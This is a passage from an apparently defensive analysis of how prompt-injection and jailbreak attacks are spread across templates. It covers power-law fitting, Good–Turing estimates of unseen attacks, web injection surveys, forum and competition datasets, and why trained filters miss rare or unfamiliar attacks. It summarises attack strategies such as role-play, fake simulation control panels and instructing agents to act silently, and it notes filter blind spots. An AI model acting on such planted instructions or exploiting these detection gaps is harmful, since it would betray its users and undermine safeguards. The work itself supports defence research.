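Other distributions can also look straight on logarithmic axes. The main alternative to the power law is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its tail is also heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, even though the exponential distribution does not have a heavy tail.

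Fitting a line to the plot can also give the wrong exponent, as Goldstein, Morris and Yen found in an experiment in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave 1.5. The standard error was only 0.1, so the mistake was not apparent from the fit. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49.

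Their test has three steps. The first is to estimate the exponent and *x*min, the smallest value from which the power law holds, because few real distributions follow one all the way down. For each candidate *x*min, the researcher fits the exponent to the data above it by maximum likelihood. The researcher then keeps the *x*min with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve.

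Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data, and *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) warns that the fit can be very bad if the data do not come from a power law. The researcher therefore checks the fit by generating a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted law, fitting a power law to each one, and measuring its distance from its own fit. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if no more than 10 percent of the artificial datasets fit worse than the real data.

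A dataset that passes the test for a power law may fit another distribution just as well. The last step is to take the ratio of the data's probability under the power law to its probability under a rival, such as a log-normal. The sign of the ratio's logarithm shows which distribution fits better, but the result is meaningful only if the logarithm is too far from zero to be a chance fluctuation.

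Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. A power law was a plausible fit for 17 of them. The comparison ruled out a log-normal for only one dataset, the sizes of files downloaded from the web, which the power law did not fit either. They found the power law truly convincing only for the word counts, and even there the comparison with a log-normal was inconclusive.

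Small samples make the problem worse. With 100 observations or fewer, the check of fit typically did not reject the log-normal or exponential samples, and estimating *x*min well took about 1,000 observations in the tail. For attacks, each template counts as one observation, however many attempts use it. The 141 templates expected in 1,000 attempts at *a* = 1.5 would probably be too few, especially since two thirds of them would appear only once.

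This may not matter much for the first premise, because a log-normal distribution can also combine a few very common templates with many rare ones. It does matter for forecasts, because, as Clauset and colleagues point out, two curves can be indistinguishable over the observed range and still give enormously different predictions beyond it. The growth laws depend on the power law continuing past the rarest template in the collection, where there are no data. If the number of templates were finite, the unseen share would eventually fall much faster than these laws predict.

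### Software testing as species discovery

The closest worked-out precedent comes from software testing. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs for a program and records whether any of them crash it. If none do after a week, the program may still contain a flaw that the fuzzer has not reached. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as the problem of an ecologist who has sampled insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species the sample missed.

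In this analogy, each input is an individual insect, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a library that reads images. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate was therefore about 7 in a million, so the fuzzer would need about 142,000 more inputs to find another new path.

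No input had crashed the program. Because a first crash would count as a new species, 7 in a million was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal a vulnerability the tool could detect. Twelve hours later the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. Estimates from a simpler method, based on the time since the last new path, were far less stable and sometimes changed by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

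Estimating how many species remain is harder than estimating their combined probability. Böhme used Chao1, a formula from ecology that adds approximately *N*₁²/(2*N*₂) to the number already found. The estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably much too high and the second was certainly too low. A rank law with infinitely many templates has no finite total to estimate.

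*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this kind of inference for vulnerabilities, partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because a fuzzer's outputs are not statistically independent.

Böhme largely avoids the identity problem by counting paths, which a tool labels automatically. Attack templates have no equivalent tool. The objection about independence is correct, because AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that led to new paths. Böhme still found fairly small errors in tests on six programs, and the errors shrank as testing continued.

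Adaptation still caused at least one clear failure. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, the inputs had covered 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The extrapolation for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the underlying problem adaptive bias. The fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns from its results, but the standard estimators assume that this chance stays the same. The paper introduces new estimators to deal with this.

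Böhme's estimates also apply only to inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files. Similarly, an estimate of the unseen share from one website or chatbot applies only to the attacks sent there, and another system may receive a different mix.

### Independent draws from a fixed distribution

The Good–Turing estimate and the growth laws assume that each attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Attackers can break this assumption by copying one another, changing their methods over time, or choosing attacks deliberately.

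Copying doesn't distort the estimate if it only makes some templates popular, because a popular template is one with a high *p*ᵢ. Bursts, in which each attempt tends to repeat the one before, do distort it. Suppose 95 percent of attempts copy the previous attempt, and the rest pick at random from 100,000 equally likely templates. A collection of 1,000 attempts would contain about 50 templates, nearly all of them in long runs.

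A template would appear just once only if two fresh picks came in a row, which happens in about 0.25 percent of attempts (0.05 × 0.05), so the Good–Turing estimate would be about 0.25 percent. But the next attempt has a 5 percent chance of being a fresh pick, and almost every fresh pick is a template not seen before, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 20. The error is far worse for an attack that arrives much later, after many fresh picks, because that attack would almost certainly use an unseen template.

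Pananjady and colleagues prove that in a model of this type the error does not disappear as the collection grows, as long as the number of possible templates stays much larger than the collection. To correct for it, they remove each attempt together with a window of neighbouring attempts, then check whether that attempt's template appears in the rest of the collection. Bursts are likely in real collections. For example, the data of Giarrusso and colleagues include prompts from the same conversation, which are hardly independent.

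Drift breaks the assumption that the distribution is fixed. Suppose the unseen share was 2 percent when an old collection was made. If a tenth of today's attacks use templates invented since then, the unseen share is now about 12 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02). More data from the old period could not reduce this below 10 percent.

The estimate can become irrelevant when attackers choose templates deliberately. If an attacker picks a template because it is missing from the collection, the next attack is certain to be unseen, even if no template in the collection appeared only once.

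## How collected attacks are distributed

The first premise is that attempts concentrate on a few templates and that many other templates appear rarely. Both claims are hard to test for jailbreaks because the companies that run chatbots hold most of the records. Injections on public web pages are easier to count because anyone can collect the pages.

### Injections on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of injections. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, where a host is roughly one website. Their list of 3,963 phrases included examples from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, along with variants made by substituting synonyms. They also searched the server indexes Censys and Shodan, because Common Crawl can miss servers that no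 other page links to.

The search returned 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked whether the matching text served as an instruction to a model. They confirmed 15,387 injections, about half of the matches. This total includes all 7,887 matches in HTTP headers (technical fields that a server sends before the page), which the reviewers accepted because the search phrases have no ordinary use there.

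The injections are spread very unevenly across the 363 templates. The most common template, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 injections, or 23 percent. The 54 most common templates cover 95 percent. The other 309 account for only about 770 injections, and 144 of those templates appear exactly once.

Of the 363 templates in the collection, 144 (about 40 percent) appear only once. If further injections arrived in the same way from the same places, the Good–Turing estimate is therefore that about 0.9 percent of them (144 / 15,387) would use a template missing from the collection. Under the rank law, the proportion of templates that appear only once approaches 1/*a*, which suggests that *a* is about 2.5 and that rare templates account for a very small share of injections.

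There are good reasons not to take these figures at face value. Taken that way, they support the premise but make it fairly harmless, because a filter that caught all 54 common templates and missed all the others would have a miss rate of 5 percent on this collection.

### Pages, hosts and sources

The table lists the ten templates that appear on the most pages, in order of their number of injections.

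| What the template asks for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| A story about a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
| Sending the user to another website | 1,262 | 1 |
| Stopping with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Repeating a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| An editorial about a given topic | 998 | 12 |
| Saying a fixed text | 550 | 1 |
| Treating the page as the authoritative source | 541 | 1 |
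| Removing certain lists and showing a fixed message | 458 | 1 |
| Giving up access to earlier content | 326 | 15 |

Five of these templates appear on only one or two hosts, yet they account for 4,274 injections, 28 percent of the total. An operator can copy an injection to hundreds of pages by adding it once to a shared page layout. Counting every copy as a separate attempt makes the estimated unseen share too low, just as bursts do.

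Counting hosts instead of injections changes which template is most common and gives rare templates more weight. The template with an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely appears on half of the 2,042 hosts, by far the most of any template, although it supplies only 7 percent of the injections. At least 148 templates each appear on only one host (the 144 that appear only once and four of those in the table). If each host had just one template, the Good–Turing estimate would be at least 148 / 2,042, or about 7 percent, nearly eight times the estimate from injections. The estimate would be lower if some hosts had several templates, and higher if more than 148 templates appeared on only one host.

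Even hosts may not be independent. The template found on 1,018 hosts has nearly the same counts as the X-LLM header field, which contains 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts, so nearly all copies of the template are probably in that field. Such uniformity might come from shared software or a copied configuration file rather than a thousand separate decisions. Counting these hosts as one deployment would roughly double the estimate again, to about 14 percent.

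Counting hosts can also undercount separate sources. A job board may carry injections from hundreds of unrelated advertisers but would count as one host. This matters for a minority of the data. In Common Crawl, website operators placed 81 percent of the injections themselves, other contributors such as advertisers placed 18 percent, and users placed about 2 percent in comments and posts.

Comparing the three sources gives a rough check on how well an estimate from one applies to another. The 12,075 injections from Common Crawl used 283 templates. The server indexes, Censys and Shodan, together contained at most 117 templates, 80 of which did not occur in Common Crawl. At least two thirds of the templates in the server indexes would therefore have been new to a filter developer who had studied only Common Crawl, even though the researchers searched for the same phrases in all three sources.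 The published counts do not show how many injections used those 80 templates, so their share of the injections in the server indexes could be small or very large.

### What a search for known phrases can find

Every injection in the collection contains at least one of the 3,963 phrases, so even the templates that appear once are unusual only in the rest of their wording. The estimate of 0.9 percent is therefore the chance that an injection containing a known phrase uses a new template. It doesn't measure how many injections contain none of the phrases.

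Suppose a fifth of the injections on the web contained none of the search phrases. Nearly all of them would use templates missing from the collection. The unseen share would be about 21 percent (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.009), and collecting more pages with the same search would hardly reduce it. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because they expect the search to have missed disguised injections, injections in languages other than English, and new variants. They also could not detect websites that show an injection only to AI visitors.

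If the search missed mostly unusual injections, it overstated the share of common templates and understated the number of rare ones. The estimate that rare templates account for only 5 percent of injections would then be too low. But the premise would still be right that a few templates account for a great many injections, because those injections exist whatever else the web contains.

A learned classifier might have found more injections, but Khodayari and colleagues judged that running one on more than a billion pages would take too much computing time. A classifier trained on known injections might also have missed unfamiliar ones.

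In April 2026, Google published a similar search. Its analysts looked for popular injection phrases in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, used Gemini to classify the matches, and then reviewed the results by hand. They reported a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no absolute numbers or counts by template. According to Khodayari and colleagues, a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks also gives no estimate of how common injections are. These industry reports confirm that injections exist on the web, but they don't provide enough data to calculate independently how concentrated the injections are.

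### What the injections are for

Many people who plant injections on websites are trying to keep AI readers away. Khodayari and colleagues classified 8,894 injections as attempts to disrupt the AI's work, which was the largest category. They classified 4,093 as attempts to protect data, such as personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 as attempts to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. These categories overlap because one injection can have several purposes.

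Attempted theft is extremely rare by comparison. Only 13 injections, on 10 hosts, try to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Google also found few attempts at theft, all crude. Most of its other examples were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, promotion of a business, or attempts to turn AI readers away. This agreement is some evidence that theft is rare, but both searches used the same archive and looked for similar phrases, so both could have missed the same more careful attempts.

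Whether these texts are attacks depends on whose rules matter. An instruction that makes an AI reader abandon its user's task is an attack to the user, even if the website's owner considers it self-defence. However, a company worried about stolen data would learn very little from this distribution, because fewer than one in a thousand of the injections are attempts to steal data. There are only thirteen such attempts, far too few to tell whether data thieves also rely mostly on a few templates.

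An injection's popularity is also a poor guide to its danger. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarize a web page, presented in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. The rate reached 8 percent for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes clues that an instruction was hidden, such as its position in a comment. A template can evidently spread to hundreds of websites without working often, possibly because the people who wrote it rarely find out whether it worked.

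### Jailbreaks on forums and in chat logs

Older collections of jailbreaks cover a different population of attackers. *Do Anything Now* collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. It identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mainly by their tags and keywords. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

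About 91 percent of the study's 131 communities of similar prompts contained fewer than nine jailbreaks. These small communities lasted 42 days on average and appeared on two of the 14 sources, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and appeared on seven. The researchers suggest that once a jailbreak proves effective, users spread it and write variants of it, while jailbreaks that do not spread soon disappear. This process would tend to produce a few large communities and many small ones.

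The unit in this study is a posted prompt, not an attempted attack. People might copy a post into a chatbot thousands of times or never use it. They also have little reason to post an exact copy of a prompt that is already on the same forum. The collection could therefore greatly understate how often attackers reuse the most popular templates. It does show that many rarely shared templates exist, although some may have been rare because they failed.

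The researchers also could not see everything that people shared. They collected posts from six Discord servers, where some users asked others not to pass prompts on to public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts, which the study calls "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Attackers who keep a prompt private because it works would be missing from most public collections, although filter developers would most like to know about them.

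*WildTeaming at Scale* drew prompts from two logs of real user chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It started with conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the answer. It then sent each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 prompts whose answers another learned filter, Llama Guard, classified as harmful.

The 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M contained 2,526 distinct tactics, and the 8,981 from WildChat contained 3,903. Together they contained 5,688, so the logs had only about 740 tactics in common, or 29 percent of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 19 percent of those in WildChat. If users of both chatbots had been drawing on the same short list of tactics, far more of them should have appeared in both logs.

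This looks like good evidence for a long tail of tactics, but part of the tail may come from letting a language model add new tactics to the list. If the model described one trick in two different enough ways, the clustering step would count it as two tactics. Inconsistent labelling, as well as users' inventiveness, could therefore explain the low overlap.

The selection method is also a problem for studying filters. One learned filter nominated the conversations, and a second helped decide which prompts stayed. An attack could enter the collection only if a filter had flagged its prompt or its answer, so the collection lacks attacks where neither was flagged. It also lacks attacks that worked on a large model but failed on the small one.

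### Attacks written in a classroom

Researchers can avoid some of these selection effects by asking people to attack a model and recording every attempt. Giarrusso and colleagues recruited 48 students and gave them two hours each to work on assigned tasks, such as getting the model to produce biased statements or reveal a hidden word. They labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by family.

| Family | Conversations | Share of all | Success rate |
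|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Poisoning the conversation | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |

The shares overlap because most conversations combined several techniques. Students clearly preferred one family, which appears in half of the conversations, but even the least common family appears in 100. Seven broad categories cannot reveal a tail of rare attacks, because each category groups unusual prompts with common ones. Students succeeded slightly more often when they slowly introduced false or harmful material into the conversation than when they used the most common family, but the slow approach had 34 successes, so the difference could be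 due to chance.

The students used role-play much more often than they used its best-known template. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a chatbot to play a character without rules, spread more widely than any other group in the forum study, but they appeared in only 22 of the classroom conversations. Role-play of any kind appeared 331 times in combination with other techniques. The students all attended the same course and attacked one small Italian model, so their habits may be weak evidence of how other attackers behave.

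### Attacks written for prizes

A much larger set comes from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). For prizes totalling $40,000, 464 people attacked 13 models acting as agents that could use tools, edit code or operate a computer for a user. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a comment in a file. The attack had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of the manipulation in its reply to the user.

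Participants made 271,588 attempts. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. These counts exclude exact repeats of an attack on the same model in the same scenario, so they do not measure word-for-word copying. An attack that differed from an earlier one by a single character counted as new.

The 50 most active participants, about 11 percent of the total, produced roughly 88 percent of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the others. Activity was similarly uneven in the forum study, where 79 percent of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, while 28 accounts kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days.

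When a few people send a large share of the attacks, the mix of attacks depends heavily on those individuals. If another 50 enthusiasts had entered, the distribution of templates might have looked quite different, no matter how many attempts were collected. The templates may or may not be concentrated too, because a prolific attacker might send one template thousands of times or write a new one for every attempt.

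Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe up to eight attack strategies in each submission. They grouped more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, then used another model and their own judgement to reduce these to 27 strategies. They then labelled every attempt with strategies from this list, with an average of four per attempt.

The most common strategy, giving a plausible reason for the harmful action, appeared in 138,511 attempts, about half of the total. The least common, emotional manipulation, appeared in 1,152. The five most common strategies accounted for about half of all labels. The distribution is strongly skewed, but the process that produced it removed any long tail by design. Reducing nearly 1,000 clusters to 27 would have eliminated any strategy that only a few people used.

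The competition's rules also affected the ranking. The second most common strategy, with 119,485 attempts, was to tell the agent to act silently. Attackers had a reason to do this because most scenarios required them to conceal the attack. In an ordinary attack on a chatbot, the attacker is also the user, so there would be no one to conceal it from.

As in the classroom, a strategy's popularity was only loosely related to its success. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, appeared in only about 5 percent of attempts and worked in 4.3 percent of those. The most popular strategy worked in 3.5 percent of the attempts that used it. Because attempts could combine strategies, these rates do not isolate the effect of any single one.

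Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that shared roughly the same template. They selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and linked those whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.8. Five of the resulting groups spanned at least three scenarios. The largest of these contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which had succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. In all of them, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel.

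A single participant contributed all 63 attacks in this group, so they show one person reusing a template rather than attackers copying one another. Each of the next three groups listed also came from a single participant, and only the fifth, with 19 attacks, came from several people. A template can therefore become common because one person finds that it works and keeps using it. For a filter developer, this is less reassuring than widespread copying, because a template known to one person may not reach any public dataset until that person has used it many times.

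The five groups contain only 117 of the 2,679 attacks, or 4 percent, but the other 96 percent were not necessarily unique. The limit of nine attacks per combination hid much of the repetition, and the search excluded groups confined to one or two scenarios. Attacks on different scenarios also contain different requests, so two uses of one template can fall below the similarity threshold. The figures are enough to establish that some templates work very broadly, but not to determine how attempts are distributed over templates.

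The competition also does not show how attackers behave when they face a filter. The organisers left filters out of the study and asked companies to turn off any built into their services, so participants had no reason to abandon a familiar template that a filter would have recognised.

### Which kind of heavy tail the data support

"Heavy tail" can refer to three properties, and the evidence is strongest for the first, which is that a few templates have enormous counts. In the web collection, this holds whether one counts injections or hosts, although the leading template changes. The large counts are real because reviewers confirmed the injections in them, though the phrase search may have missed others.

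The evidence that rare templates together make up a large share of attacks is much weaker. In the web collection, the unseen share ranges from about 1 percent for injections to perhaps 14 percent for independent deployments, without adjusting for injections that lack a known phrase. The chat logs suggest a larger share, but they count tactics that a language model named. Neither the forums nor the competition provides counts of attempts per template. The first premise is therefore plausible for jailbreaks typed into chatbots, but these collections do not measure it.

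The collections contain almost no evidence on the third property, that rare attacks cause most of the harm. The competition scored attacks on whether they achieved a fixed goal and did not estimate damage. On the web, the 13 attempts at theft might have done more harm than thousands of requests for random numbers, but nobody recorded what any of them achieved outside the laboratory.

The evidence does not establish that these distributions are power laws. Khodayari and colleagues plot the frequency of their templates by rank but do not fit a curve. Dziemian and colleagues call participants' contributions a Pareto distribution, another name for a power law, but do not report testing this. Neither paper compares a power law with a log-normal or any other alternative.

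A single rank law does not seem to fit the web data. If *a* were 2.5, as the proportion of single templates suggests, the most common template would account for about 75 percent of the injections, and a sample of this size would contain only about 60 templates. The sample actually contains 363 templates, and the most common accounts for 23 percent of the injections. Lowering *a* to about 1.74 would give roughly the right number of templates, but the most common would still account for about half of the injections. The real distribution is flatter at the top than a rank law with the same number of templates.

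A power law might still hold above some minimum count, but Clauset and colleagues' method cannot locate that minimum well from only 363 templates, 144 of which have a count of one. Any forecast of how many more attacks a developer would have to collect to halve the unseen share would therefore assume a curve that the data have not confirmed.

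## Why filters trained on known attacks miss rare ones

The second premise is that a filter trained on observed attacks misses rare attacks more often than common ones, for three possible reasons. Rare templates have little influence on training. The filter may learn to recognise where its training examples came from instead of what makes them attacks. Many harmless prompts are also as unusual as rare attacks, so an operator cannot block everything unusual. The evidence is much stronger for attacks absent from the training data than for attacks that are rare in it.

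### The weight of rare templates in training

Training reduces a filter's average error over its examples, so errors on a template that supplies 400 examples can count 400 times as much as the error on a template that appears once. This does no harm if the filter can classify both templates correctly. But if the filter can barely distinguish a rare attack from 30 harmless prompts, blocking all 31 would cause 30 errors and letting them all through would cause one, so training tends to produce a filter that lets the attack through.

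Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated what such errors cost. In this theory, the data come from many subpopulations, and the learner does not know in advance which of them are common. For attacks, a subpopulation could be a template. If the learner has *n* training examples, then

expected error ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[*k*₁].

Here opt is the lowest expected error that any learner could achieve, and *k*₁ is the number of training examples that the learner gets wrong among those that are the only one from their subpopulation. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on. The cost of each error is

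τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. Since α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once, τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that do. The rare subpopulations therefore add to the total error in proportion to their weight in future data.

Feldman describes a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17 percent of the training examples are each the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that failed to fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

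In the invented collection of 1,000 attempts, 50 templates appeared once and 20 appeared twice. By an extension of the Good–Turing estimate, those 50 templates have a combined probability of about 2 × 20 / 1,000, or 4 percent. A filter that learned none of them would miss about 4 percent of future attacks, plus any it missed among the 5 percent that use unseen templates.

Some of those 50 templates may never appear again, and learning those would be useless, but a single example doesn't show whether its template will return. In Feldman's theory, the best strategy is therefore to memorise every label, which means classifying an example correctly even when the rest of the data isn't enough to predict its label.

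This theory describes how much accuracy a model loses by failing to learn rare examples, but it does not predict that a filter will fail to learn them. Feldman wanted to explain why large neural networks typically classify 95 to 100 percent of their training examples correctly, including the odd ones. Techniques that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model, reduce accuracy more on rare subpopulations than on common ones. This could matter for filters, which developers often keep small so that checking every message takes little computation.

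Two of the theory's assumptions may not hold for attacks. The first is that the learner cannot infer the label of a rare subpopulation from other subpopulations. A rare attack may share enough features with common ones for a filter to catch it without having seen an example. The second, which Feldman calls coupling, is that learning one member of a subpopulation helps with the rest. A filter that learned to recognise one memorised wording of a template, but not its variants, would gain very little.

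### What a few examples can do

An experiment in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) suggests that a filter may need only a few examples of an attack type. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories and trained a small language model to separate the attacks from the harmless prompts. The filter was 100 percent accurate on a random tenth of the training pool that was held back for testing. However, 70 percent of these test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

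Akhi then tested the filter on three types of attack absent from its training data, along with familiar types and harmless prompts. Accuracy was 75.5 percent, not far above the 66 percent that a filter would get by labeling every prompt an attack. Among the new types, the filter caught only 18 percent of attacks written in encoded or scrambled text but 88 percent of those that split an instruction into pieces, so novelty alone did not make an attack hard to catch.

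Adding 24 examples of these two types raised accuracy from 66.7 to 96.5 percent on a test of the remaining attacks of both types and the harmless prompts. Adding 120 examples did no better. The filter also caught attacks whose encodings and introductory phrases did not appear among the 24 examples. By contrast, using a larger model or training on all the familiar data instead of a quarter of it made no clear difference to results on the original test.

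The 24 examples were about 1 percent of the attacks in the training data. In this experiment, a few examples were enough to avoid the serious problem caused by having none. The data were synthetic and the attacks within each type were quite uniform, so a more varied type might need more examples. A developer can also write or generate examples of an attack that is rare in real traffic, so it need not be rare in the training data.

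The extra examples made the filter much worse at recognizing harmless prompts that used encoded text. In Akhi's test of 50 such prompts, the proportion it classified correctly fell from 92 percent to 9.3 percent. All the encoded text in the training data was malicious, so the filter had apparently learned to treat encoding itself as an attack.

### Features that mark a dataset

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working in simulated settings, a lookup table that used only the setting to guess whether a run had been attacked was right 86.1 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common class would have been right 55.8 percent of the time. A learned filter could use this shortcut to get a respectable score on the benchmark without learning anything about attacks.

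Filters can easily learn shortcuts from pooled prompts because many public datasets contain only one class. After Fomin merged two of the 18 pooled datasets for testing, six of the resulting 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. One of the harmless datasets consists of business emails from Enron. A filter that recognised their format could label them all correctly without checking for attacks.

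Fomin trained filters on the activations of language models and tested them in two ways to find out how much this matters. Ordinary cross-validation divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four, so the filter trains on prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others.

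The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 mentioned earlier was in the AUC of a filter on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The filter therefore scored the harmless prompt higher in 0.4 percent of such pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8 percent when Fomin withheld whole datasets.

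The gap appeared in all four language models that Fomin tested both ways. Each had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, and withholding datasets from training lowered it by 0.080 to 0.165. Part of this drop could come from combining the scores of separately trained filters, whose scales may differ, but accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell. On six datasets that came with their own test prompts, the Llama filter was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points less accurate when its training data excluded the dataset being tested.

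Fomin then looked for features that depended on particular datasets. A tool called a sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any one prompt. A simple filter assigns each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, and Fomin measured how well that weight survived the removal of a dataset:

*r*ⱼ = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ over all datasets *i*,

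where *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight after training without dataset *i*. If *r*ⱼ was below 0.5, meaning that removing a single dataset cut the weight by more than half, Fomin counted the feature as a shortcut. By this rule, 28 percent of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama, and 44 percent were for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 14 to 56 percent.

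These features may not cause the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama filter, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the two classes, and penalising the filter for using information that identified the dataset. Overall results on withheld datasets ranged from 1.75 percentage points worse to 0.7 points better. Fomin did not try every setting, so better-tuned versions might work better.

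In one failed attempt, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points on one withheld collection of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on a collection of attacks against tool-using agents. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one can damage the other.

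### Filters that depend on the format

Publicly released filters also depend heavily on what their training inputs looked like. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on indirect prompt injections, setting each filter's threshold on each benchmark so that it blocked 1 percent of the harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo, where attacks appear in the output of an agent's tools.

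PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, which probably explains its high score there. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts from InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed the InjecAgent attacks inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of those it had trained on and 55.8 percent of the others. Having seen an attack's exact wording did not help once the surrounding text changed, so the coupling that Feldman's theory assumes did not hold here.

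Horizon-Labs, the most successful filter in the two agent benchmarks, was trained on inputs that resembled tool output but shared no data with any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. A filter can therefore easily catch attacks that are new to it if they arrive in a familiar format. But Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7 percent of the attacks in BIPIA.

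### Rare attacks and withheld datasets

A withheld dataset is only a rough stand-in for a rare attack. A filter can do badly on one because it contains common attacks in a format the filter has not seen, or because it differs from the training data in writing style or in what its makers considered malicious. A rare attack may also come in a format the filter has already seen.

Fomin's results suggest that such differences matter a great deal. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama filter caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench and 42.8 percent of HarmBench when each was withheld from training. When Fomin withheld all the datasets in a category at once, accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8 to 69.8 percent, so training on one jailbreak dataset had barely helped with the other. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent, so training on a related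 dataset had helped a lot in that category.

In another study, *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found no sign that filters do worse on less common types of attack. They trained a filter on six types of prompt injection and measured how many of each it caught. The most common type, which openly tells the model to disregard its instructions, made up 29 percent of the attacks and had the lowest detection rate, 95.8 percent. The least common type, encoded attacks, made up 9 percent, and the filter caught 99.9 percent of them.

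However, even the least common type made up 9 percent of that collection, or more than 1,600 attacks, so it was not rare. The same language model also wrote many of the encoded attacks in both the training and test data, which probably made them easier to recognise.

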